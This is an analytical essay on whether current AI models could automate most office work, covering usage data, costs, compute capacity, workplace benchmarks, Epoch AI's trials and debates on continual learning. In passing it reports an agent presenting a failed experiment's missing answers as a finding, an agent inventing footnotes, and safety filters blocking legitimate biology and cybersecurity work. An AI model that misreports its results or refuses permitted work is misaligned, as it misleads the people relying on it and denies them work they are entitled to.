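OpenAI has made the gap between ability and use part of its message to governments. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment*, from the same month, defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. These definitions are quite different, because people could use a tool heavily without getting much value from it.

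OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, used by subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan. Users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber, and the leading countries used three times as many per user as the lagging ones.

None of this measures what the models could do for the median user. OpenAI partly concedes this in a footnote that calls the comparison an imperfect proxy. The heaviest users may have jobs with more problems that suit a chatbot. If a programmer uses seven times as much reasoning as a receptionist, it doesn't follow that the receptionist would benefit from using more. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but those workers may also have had more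 suitable tasks.

Its figures on unused tools are more persuasive. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations, 19 percent had never used data analysis, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search. Their employers had already paid for these tools, so neither price nor procurement explains why they went unused. But we don't know how much work the tools would have saved.

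Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates heavier use of reasoning with higher productivity, and that OpenAI doesn't mention it would benefit most from the extra use. The second objection is hard to answer, because OpenAI sells the computing it urges countries to use more of and advertises its partnerships with governments in the same document.

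OpenAI also invested in the idea in May 2026 by launching the OpenAI Deployment Company, which sends engineers to work inside client firms. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company started with $4 billion from OpenAI and more than a dozen other backers, at a $14 billion valuation, and that OpenAI had reportedly promised the outside backers a minimum return of 17.5 percent. About 150 engineers and deployment specialists were to come from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. A second deal would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* notes that Anthropic has a similar arrangement with private equity firms.

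Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that customers need help "going from pilot to production". The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* went further and said that model performance was no longer the bottleneck. The investment suggests that OpenAI believes integration is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that integration is the only one. A capable new employee usually learns how a company works with some help from colleagues. If an AI worker needs a team of visiting engineers to do the same, that may be partly because the model lacks an ability that the employee has.

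### Cost and computing capacity

Even a model that could do every office task would be of limited use if it cost more than office staff or if there were too few chips to run it.

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to Simon Willison, who writes a blog about AI tools. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so it takes in far more than it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, with 80 percent of the input at the lower price for text the system has already processed. If that price is a tenth of the normal one, a single step costs 12 cents:

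- 5,000 tokens of new input: 5 cents
- 20,000 tokens of repeated input: 2 cents
- 1,000 tokens of output: 5 cents

A task of 200 such steps would cost $24. Suppose the same task takes a clerk three hours at $40 an hour, or $120. If the clerk needs 45 minutes to check the agent's work and has to redo a quarter of the tasks from scratch, the average cost with the agent is $84 ($24 for the model, $30 for checking and $30 for redoing), a saving of $36. But if checking takes two hours, the cost rises to $134 and the firm would do better without the agent. With these numbers, the time people spend checking matters more than the price of the model.

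Heavy use can still be expensive. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 in tokens a day, which would come to $75,000 over 250 working days. That could be worthwhile for a highly paid engineer, but it is more than many clerks earn.

Whether enough chips exist depends on how much AI each worker would use. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's staff were using about 1 million output tokens per person per day. If all the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States did the same, they would need about 1.2 billion output tokens a second, averaged over 24 hours. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025, which provide about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could produce 6 billion a second if each request had 25,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, which is closer to a long agent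 session.

Those chips could have supported all American office workers at Meta's level of use in the first case, but fewer than half in the second. Both estimates assume the workers use Kimi K2.6, an open model that is probably smaller than the best closed ones. They also assume people work with AI, and agents that replaced those people might need far more computing power.

However, the capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Li estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while total computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

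Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of the memory that AI chips require to estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough agents on top models to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This assumes the agents run around the clock and use all the chips. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye conservatively assume that only a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. A fifth of their range is 28 million to 140 million full-time employees, roughly the scale of American office work but smaller than the world's. Delays in building data centres could push these dates back, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

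Computing power could thus limit full deployment for some years, but it doesn't look like a permanent obstacle. Douglas thought a severe shortage was highly likely in 2027 and 2028. In May 2026, Epoch AI also expected a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. By October, Li and Bye were also considering the possibility of a glut of agents with too little work. Their estimate implies that, at current prices, customers would have to find enough valuable work for agents to justify spending $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year on AI, which is 14 to 29 percent of Mechanize's figure for all American pay.

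AI prices will probably keep falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the equivalent price did for any earlier transformative technology. But part of the drop comes from newly trained small models that match older large ones, and that part would stop if progress halted. Better chips and more efficient software would still make existing models cheaper to run. Epoch AI already assumes a model of fixed size in its estimate of 3.4-fold annual growth in capacity.

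## How current models perform on real work

The cost example in the last section assumed that a clerk redoes a quarter of the agent's tasks from scratch. That number was made up, but the real one matters a lot. Several groups have tried to measure it by giving models work that people were paid to do. Their results range from "as good as an expert" to "almost never acceptable", mostly because they asked for different things and graded the work differently.

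### Documents, projects and mouse clicks

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is the most favourable to AI. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The model gets the instructions and any files it needs, and produces a finished document. Someone from the same occupation then compares it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which.

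At launch, the best model won or tied a little under half of these comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 soon matched the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Anson Ho, who wrote it, thinks GDPval has failed as an early indicator of automation, because the models matched the experts while AI's economic effects stayed muted. That is a bit harsh, since slow adoption would also keep the effects muted. But models had already matched experts on the test by early 2026, so it can't show much about what the models of late 2026 are unable to do.

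The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as an animated video or a set of architectural drawings. The typical project had taken a freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, according to the newsletter AiBL. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), about 46 percent of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36 percent were incomplete or in unusable formats. Better software around the model might well fix a corrupt video file, but an ugly video is a different problem. These results are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to current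 models.

The data company Mercor published the APEX-Agents benchmark in January 2026. Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which are set in simulated offices where the agent has to search folders, messages and spreadsheets for what it needs. The agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. In the first results, the top model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24 percent of the tasks on the first attempt.

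SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, built GDPx, a newer and deliberately harder test with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 follows with 16.4 percent. The best score had been 12 percent at the start of November 2026. Safety filters lower both leaders' scores by sometimes blocking work on biology or cybersecurity.

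Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where the best models will matter most. Their approach makes sense for ranking frontier models, but GDPval's is better for judging whether AI could automate most office employment, because an economy has far more administrators than chip designers. The 19.3 percent figure does not measure the share of ordinary office work that GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

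OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary programs through the screen. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 72.6 percent in September 2026 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent. The scores include partial credit, so Astra did not necessarily finish 72.6 percent of the tasks. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, though most office work needs it, and gave no human score.

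The same announcement includes results on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent and Astra 41.4 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 17.4 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 percent. If ability is the main obstacle, one would expect jumps like these from one model to the next.

### How long a task the models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Most of its tasks involve software. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. People often misread a five-hour horizon as meaning that the model works for five hours, or even that it can do any job that takes a person five hours.

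METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent success. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50 percent horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this much too conservative.

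By then the measurements had become very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly every task in the test and few very long ones remained. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

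METR revised the test in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results.

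METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Inside the AI companies

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, so data from workplaces is valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

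Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". That is hard to reconcile with a 75 percent failure rate unless the two groups asked for very different kinds of engineering, which seems likely.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the company data to dispute the time horizons. One extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate at 80 percent success and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work.

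The comparison overstates the gap somewhat. METR never measured the 26.7-hour figure, which is for the best models available, and these may not be the ones in the company data. When Naam matches the models, the ratio for OpenAI drops from 133 to 33. Naam also discusses the possibility that some of the internal tasks were impossible, but a factor of 33 is still large, and a great many tasks would have to be impossible to account for it.

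### A rising tide

All of this concerns research and software more than ordinary office work, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by MIT researchers, covers a much wider range of jobs. According to Krass in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, the researchers started with more than 11,000 tasks from government descriptions of occupations and had GPT-4 pick out those where AI might cut the time a person needs by at least 10 percent. For each text-based task, they wrote two specific assignments, which 40 language models completed. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 1 meant starting again from scratch and 7 meant just good enough to use without edits.

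The study covered more than 3,000 tasks and collected over 17,000 ratings. The researchers compared two ways AI might improve. In a "crashing wave," it goes from nearly always failing at a small group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide," success rates on most tasks increase a little at a time. They found a lot of evidence for the rising tide and little for crashing waves. Success rates ranged from 47 to 73 percent across families of occupations, with legal work somewhat below the rest.

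This helps workers who want time to adapt, as the researchers point out, but it makes it harder for an employer to hand over a job today. If AI succeeded at every task in one department and none in another, the employer could automate the first and leave the second alone. With a success rate around 60 percent in most departments, someone has to check the work in each of them to find the 40 percent or so that failed.

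The exact percentages matter less, because the 40 models varied in quality and the best models of late 2026 probably do better. On the other hand, GPT-4 had already removed the tasks where AI seemed unhelpful, and each remaining task was short text work with explicit instructions from the researchers. The researchers also project success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most text-based tasks by 2029, but this projection assumes continued progress, so it doesn't apply if progress halts.

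### Trying to hand over a job at Epoch AI

In February 2026, Ho tried to automate his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code quickly produced something that looked good, but some features were missing and many of its predictions differed wildly from the real model's. The second task was to write an article from supplied survey data. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, but he still thought it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch.

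The third task, which should have been the easiest, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and its Substack newsletter. This takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. Claude struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT's agent got the main text into Substack but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

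Ho gave each task a 5 to 10 percent chance of being automated by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by a date between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task. He expected to keep his job even after AI could do all three, because he would move on to whatever it still couldn't do.

In October 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building data tools and planning experiments. Stewart explains that each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting on average 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

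Hong and colleagues call this a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it. They also warn that meeting 65 percent of the criteria doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Because the report looked finished, this error made it worse than useless.

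*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two new leading models and four others in November. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

Eleven tasks at one small research group don't represent the economy, and the one-attempt rule is stricter than what most employees face. Ho mentions that his own drafts usually get a lot of comments from colleagues. But the test is especially relevant here because it rules out most of the common explanations for poor results. The models had the files, accounts and instructions they needed, and the people assigning the work were AI experts who wanted to know how well the models could do it.

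### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert judges the document at least as good as a human expert's | Parity with experts, early 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Partial credit for operating programs | 72.6%, September 2026 |
| MIT study | A worker could use the text without edits | 47–73% by job family |
| Epoch AI's tasks | Share of an employee's criteria met | 65%, October 2026 |
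| APEX-Agents | Every requirement met at the first attempt | 24%, January 2026 |
| GDPx | All or nothing in law and finance | 19.3%, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the whole project | 2.5%, October 2025 |

The dates differ, so the table is not a fair ranking. But the tests near the top mostly ask for one self-contained piece of work or give partial credit, while those near the bottom ask for a complete, usable result.

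A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is measured by the share of requirements it meets or the share of projects it completes. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model has a 65 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 65 percent, but it meets all ten only about 1.3 percent of the time. Even at 90 percent per requirement, it would complete only about 35 percent of projects.

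The tests also differ in who finds the relevant information. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had already chosen the relevant files and the kind of document to produce, which can be a large part of the work. On APEX-Agents, the agent has to search for the right file. In a test at Epoch AI, Fable 5.1 had to infer the house style from many examples, and it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had drawn a simple one.

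Comparing a model's document with an expert's reveals little about how serious the model's worst mistakes are. Suppose an accountant writes slightly better reports than a colleague nine times out of ten, but invents a bank account the tenth time. The accountant would be fired for that, despite winning 90 percent of the comparisons.

### How errors add up

Small error rates compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps correctly (0.99^100) and about a 13 percent chance of completing 200.

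This calculation, popular with sceptics, is too pessimistic because many mistakes do little harm and agents notice some of their own, for example when a program crashes. An agent that makes mistakes just as often but repairs half of them completes the 100 steps 61 percent of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

An outside check can help even more, especially if it comes early. The following figures apply if the agent redoes any work that fails the check and its second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

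| Checking | Correct results | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 |
| A perfect check at the end | 100% | 273 |
| A perfect check after every 10 steps | 100% | 111 |
| A check after every 10 steps that misses a fifth of the faulty work | 81% | 108 |

Checking every ten steps adds little to the agent's work, but it means at least ten checks per job. These could easily cost more than the agent if a person has to do them. Automated checks cost almost nothing, which is one reason agents are more useful for coding than for most office work. Much of the work of integrating agents well would be building automated checks.

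Second attempts are often worse than this assumes. An agent that misunderstands a client's request will probably misunderstand it again. Astra didn't treat the missing answers in its experiment as an error, so it had no reason to correct them.

The measured horizons also suggest that accumulated errors are only part of the problem. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate throughout a task, its 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. The gap seems larger in OpenAI's research. At a constant error rate, 46 percent success on tasks of about three hours would imply 80 percent success on tasks of roughly 50 minutes, whereas Naam's ratio implies about 12 minutes.

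These calculations are rough, but they agree. The agents fail at too many short tasks for the failures to be explained by chance errors accumulating over many steps. They seem mostly unable to do some kinds of work, whatever the length, as the contrast between checking training runs and writing inference code also suggests. Extra checks would stop bad work from being used, but those tasks would still be left undone.

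### What better integration could change

Nearly all of these tests use a general-purpose scaffold in a workplace that nobody has adapted to AI. A better scaffold raised Astra's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, so the workplace tests could seriously understate what existing models would achieve after years of integration.

Some of the failures look easy to fix this way. A programmer could write a script to move Ho's footnotes to Substack, so that no agent had to click through the menus. An automatic test could compare the rebuilt economic model's predictions with the original's and have the agent keep revising until the two matched. A chart template would probably have prevented much of Fable 5.1's clutter.

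The fix for the experiment is less clear. Epoch AI could add a rule that the agent must investigate missing answers before interpreting them, and that would catch this mistake. But the next experiment would go wrong in some other way, and somebody would have to notice and write another rule. A human researcher also makes such mistakes at first, but usually learns something more general from them. The next section covers whether a model with good notes could do the same. These tests can't settle that question, because they mostly give the model one attempt, with no chance to learn from earlier ones.

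A better test of integration would keep the same model in the same job for a year while the people around it improved its tools, instructions and checks. Work inside OpenAI is probably the closest thing available, though the company keeps switching to newer models. Its researchers know the models as well as anyone and have strong reasons to use them, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Their agents still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, which is hard to blame on a lack of effort by the company. But AI research is harder than most office work, so agents could still succeed much more often at handling invoices or insurance claims.

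Epoch AI's experience with simple charts also suggests that the models' ability was the obstacle to automation, at least at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt. The staff have already partly automated that task in their daily work, though a large bank would have taken longer. But even a small organisation full of AI experts could not hand over any of the tasks still in the test without someone to check and repair the result. On this evidence, today's models fall well short of automating most office jobs without supervision. They could still have a larger effect than the internet if checking and repairing their work takes much less time than a person would need to do it.

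## Whether AI workers need to learn on the job

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience on the job, and frontier models do very little of it. If a manager corrects a report, a human author will usually remember the correction on the next project, but a model will start that project as it started the last one unless somebody has put the correction in its instructions or notes. Patel thinks this is the main reason companies still pay people for work that models can apparently do. If he is right, most office jobs would survive many years of integration.

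### Patel's argument

By June 2025, Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. They rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, picked out clips to post online and helped him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. The tasks were short and self-contained, with text as both input and output, so he couldn't blame the score on slow managers or clumsy software.

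He was bothered most that the tools stayed at five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone designing exercises for them. With a model, he could only keep rewriting the instructions, which helped far less.

Models do adapt within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he replaced them with his own. It then began making good suggestions because it had his paragraphs to work from. But it made bad suggestions again at the start of the next session.

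He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. The analogy is a little unfair, because hardly anyone learns a physical skill from text, while a lot of office knowledge, such as which customers pay late, fits in a sentence. It works better for judgment, such as an editor's sense of when a conversation has started to drag.

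Patel drew on this experience, not a calculation, when he estimated that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if progress halted. He expected models to do many subtasks tolerably well, but thought that collecting more data on office work, as Douglas and Bricken proposed, would not make them capable of working as employees. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that continual learning is important.

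Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument about the cost of training models for each task. At a dinner, a biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel objects that the training would have to fit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and that her next task would need another round of training. Patel adds that people do a hundred such tasks a day, and that these change from day to day.

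Coding agents have probably weakened this example since. An agent can write the program that trains a small image classifier, so most of the remaining work is the biologist's labelling of cells and checking of results. If that takes her eight hours and she would otherwise spend 100 hours a year on the slides, the project is clearly worthwhile. But jobs contain a lot of tasks that take only five hours a year, and if the slides were one of them, she might do better to show a new colleague a dozen examples than to train a classifier.

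Patel also saw a contradiction in AI companies paying for simulated exercises in which models practise using a web browser or Excel, since these would be pointless if models were about to start picking up such skills by themselves. Amodei told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that the exercises are meant to make models generalise, as language models did once developers trained them on a broad range of internet text. Even if that works, general skill with spreadsheets doesn't include knowledge specific to a firm, such as which of its spreadsheets is out of date.

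### What a model can keep without retraining

A model's knowledge is in its weights and its context window, but nothing passes from the context to the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new lasting memories. Engineers can work around this limitation in several ways without changing the weights.

The simplest option is a very long context window that holds everything, including details that nobody knew would matter. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. That seems about right, since a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. But six months in a job is about 1,000 working hours, and Patel asked how contexts could grow to the 10 million or 100 million tokens that this might require.

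Amodei called that an engineering problem, not a research problem. The chips have to store intermediate results for every token in the context, in the key-value cache, which takes a lot of memory. Users also report that models make worse use of very long contexts. Amodei said this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer. Fixing it requires more training, which would not be available if progress strictly halted.

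Long contexts are also expensive. If an agent carries a million tokens of background about the firm through a 200-step task, the background costs $10 at the first step and $1 at each of the other 199, at the Astra prices in the earlier cost example. The background alone therefore costs $209, compared with $120 for the clerk in that example to do the whole task.

Saved notes are much cheaper, at about a cent for a thousand words. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses a long session into a summary and continues from there, and a scaffold can keep files of lessons for later sessions. But the model has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it.

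Retrieval keeps the firm's documents outside the model. Software typically divides them into passages, represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and puts the passages closest to the current question into the context window. This preserves the original wording and works with very large archives. However, the agent sees only what the search finds. If a complaint from March explains an odd clause in an October contract, but the two documents don't mention the same things, the search will probably miss the connection. Retrieval also can't supply knowledge that nobody wrote down, and somebody has to manage access rights and remove outdated files.

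### Changing the weights for one employer

Fine-tuning puts the knowledge into the model's weights, which is closer to how a person learns. The change lasts and takes up no room in the context window.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If one layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000. W contains 64 million numbers, while A and B together contain 256,000, or 0.4 percent as many.

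Doing this once is routine, but doing it after every week's work is much harder because new training can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports on a September 2026 conversation between Patel and three AI researchers, including Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. O'Neill said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, both with ordinary fine-tuning on examples and with a related method called on-policy distillation.

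According to O'Neill, reinforcement learning preserves general abilities better because it changes the weights very little. For the same reason, it can't add much new knowledge. It also makes poor use of experience. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model trained to predict text can learn from every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can take thousands or even millions of tokens of work to produce a single bit of information. If a podcast releases 100 episodes a year and its AI editor learns only whether each edit was acceptable, it gets at most 100 bits a year, about enough to store 12 letters. A human editor can learn more than that from one remark about why a joke should have stayed in.

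Running a separate model for each employer is also inefficient, a problem Patel discusses in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Chips have to load a model's weights to generate text, and one load can serve many customers only if they share the same weights. Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. One person with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. A five-person firm, unlike a large bank, could not use a private copy heavily enough to run it efficiently, so it would have to hope that something like LoRA is enough, since customers can then share the main weights.

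### Is learning really the bottleneck?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to Patel's June essay that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. He thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that a model could do the same using feedback from colleagues and its own checks. Current models are worse at this because they need more experience to improve as much (they have lower sample efficiency) and are less reliable at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for judging it favourably. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that AI companies are reducing. He thought fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

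Learning as efficiently as a person may also be a far higher standard than most jobs require. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations of computation, and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, over 3,000 times as many. A model that used all that computation as efficiently as a brain would be vastly superhuman. Developers can make up for inefficient learning by training a model on much more data and providing it to every customer, though this helps least with whatever is specific to one firm.

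Greenblatt also thought other weaknesses usually mattered more. In mid-2025, coding agents could not match programmers who had three hours for a task, and he blamed this mostly on the agents getting confused or working poorly on their own, not on their being new to the project. Software agents have since improved a lot without learning on the job as people do, which supports his view. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50 percent time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas.

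But this depended on better models, so it doesn't support the case that existing models would already be transformative. Greenblatt himself shared Patel's doubt that massive white-collar automation would happen without further AI progress.

Amodei replied to Patel that reading can replace experience. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's codebase, whereas a model reads it into the context window and starts work. He said unfamiliarity with the codebase was not one of the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the project, and he didn't know how many other jobs had anything like it. Amodei thought Patel had conceded the point, since this meant a model could get everything it needed from the context if somebody had written it down.

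Amodei seems right about the principle, but that leaves open how much office knowledge is written down, or could be. Firms could record more of it. An insurer, for example, could have its claims handlers note why they approve unusual claims, which would give an agent a lot to read after five years. This would be extra work for the handlers, and some might not want to help an agent replace them. Other knowledge is hard to write down at all, as when an editor can tell that a cut is wrong but can't say why. The best record of that knowledge is probably a large number of examples, and it isn't clear how well a model would generalise from them.

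When Patel asked when AI could match a video editor with six months' experience, Amodei imagined a system that would study earlier interviews, audience reactions and the history of edits, and ask the staff questions. He guessed that this was one to three years away, and said that models first had to become more reliable at operating a computer. Like Douglas and Bricken, he was defending today's methods rather than today's models, and he thought that training on more tasks, together with long contexts, might be enough without continual learning.

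In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks models stuck at roughly their 2025 level would still be transformative, because people would redesign work around what the models do well. He attributes much of Patel's trouble with the models to how Patel uses them. If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to show a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. He could also add a code comment explaining why an improvement is there if Claude Code keeps undoing it, although Mowshowitz said he didn't know whether that would work yet.

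These suggestions are sensible and easy to follow, but they help mainly when the user already knows what the model needs to remember, whereas a good employee works out much of that alone.

His point about investment is harder to answer. Employers often lose money on a new employee for years, and American doctors need college, four years of medical school and a long residency. Hardly anyone puts comparable effort into customising an AI system, which makes sense while a better model is likely to appear within months. If progress halted, a customised model would stay useful for much longer, so fixed models would probably do more than they do now. That doesn't settle whether they would do most office jobs. Mowshowitz and Patel could both be right, because Mowshowitz's claim is about something like the lowest threshold, a larger effect than the internet's, while Patel's 25 percent is about employment.

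### What changed in 2026

In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

Updates have become more frequent. According to Zhang, O'Neill gave the example of Composer, the model behind the code editor Cursor. The company tests a new version on internal benchmarks every five hours, releasing it if it has improved and discarding it otherwise. That is faster than in the AI 2027 forecast. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in reply to Patel's June essay that the forecast had developers fine-tuning their models weekly and eventually daily, on more and more data from real jobs, in a clumsy early form of continual learning around the start of 2027.

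However, Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes frequent releases, which can feel like continual learning, from a model that updates itself based on how it failed. Composer's updates look more like frequent releases. They would also end if progress halted, since each update is a better model.

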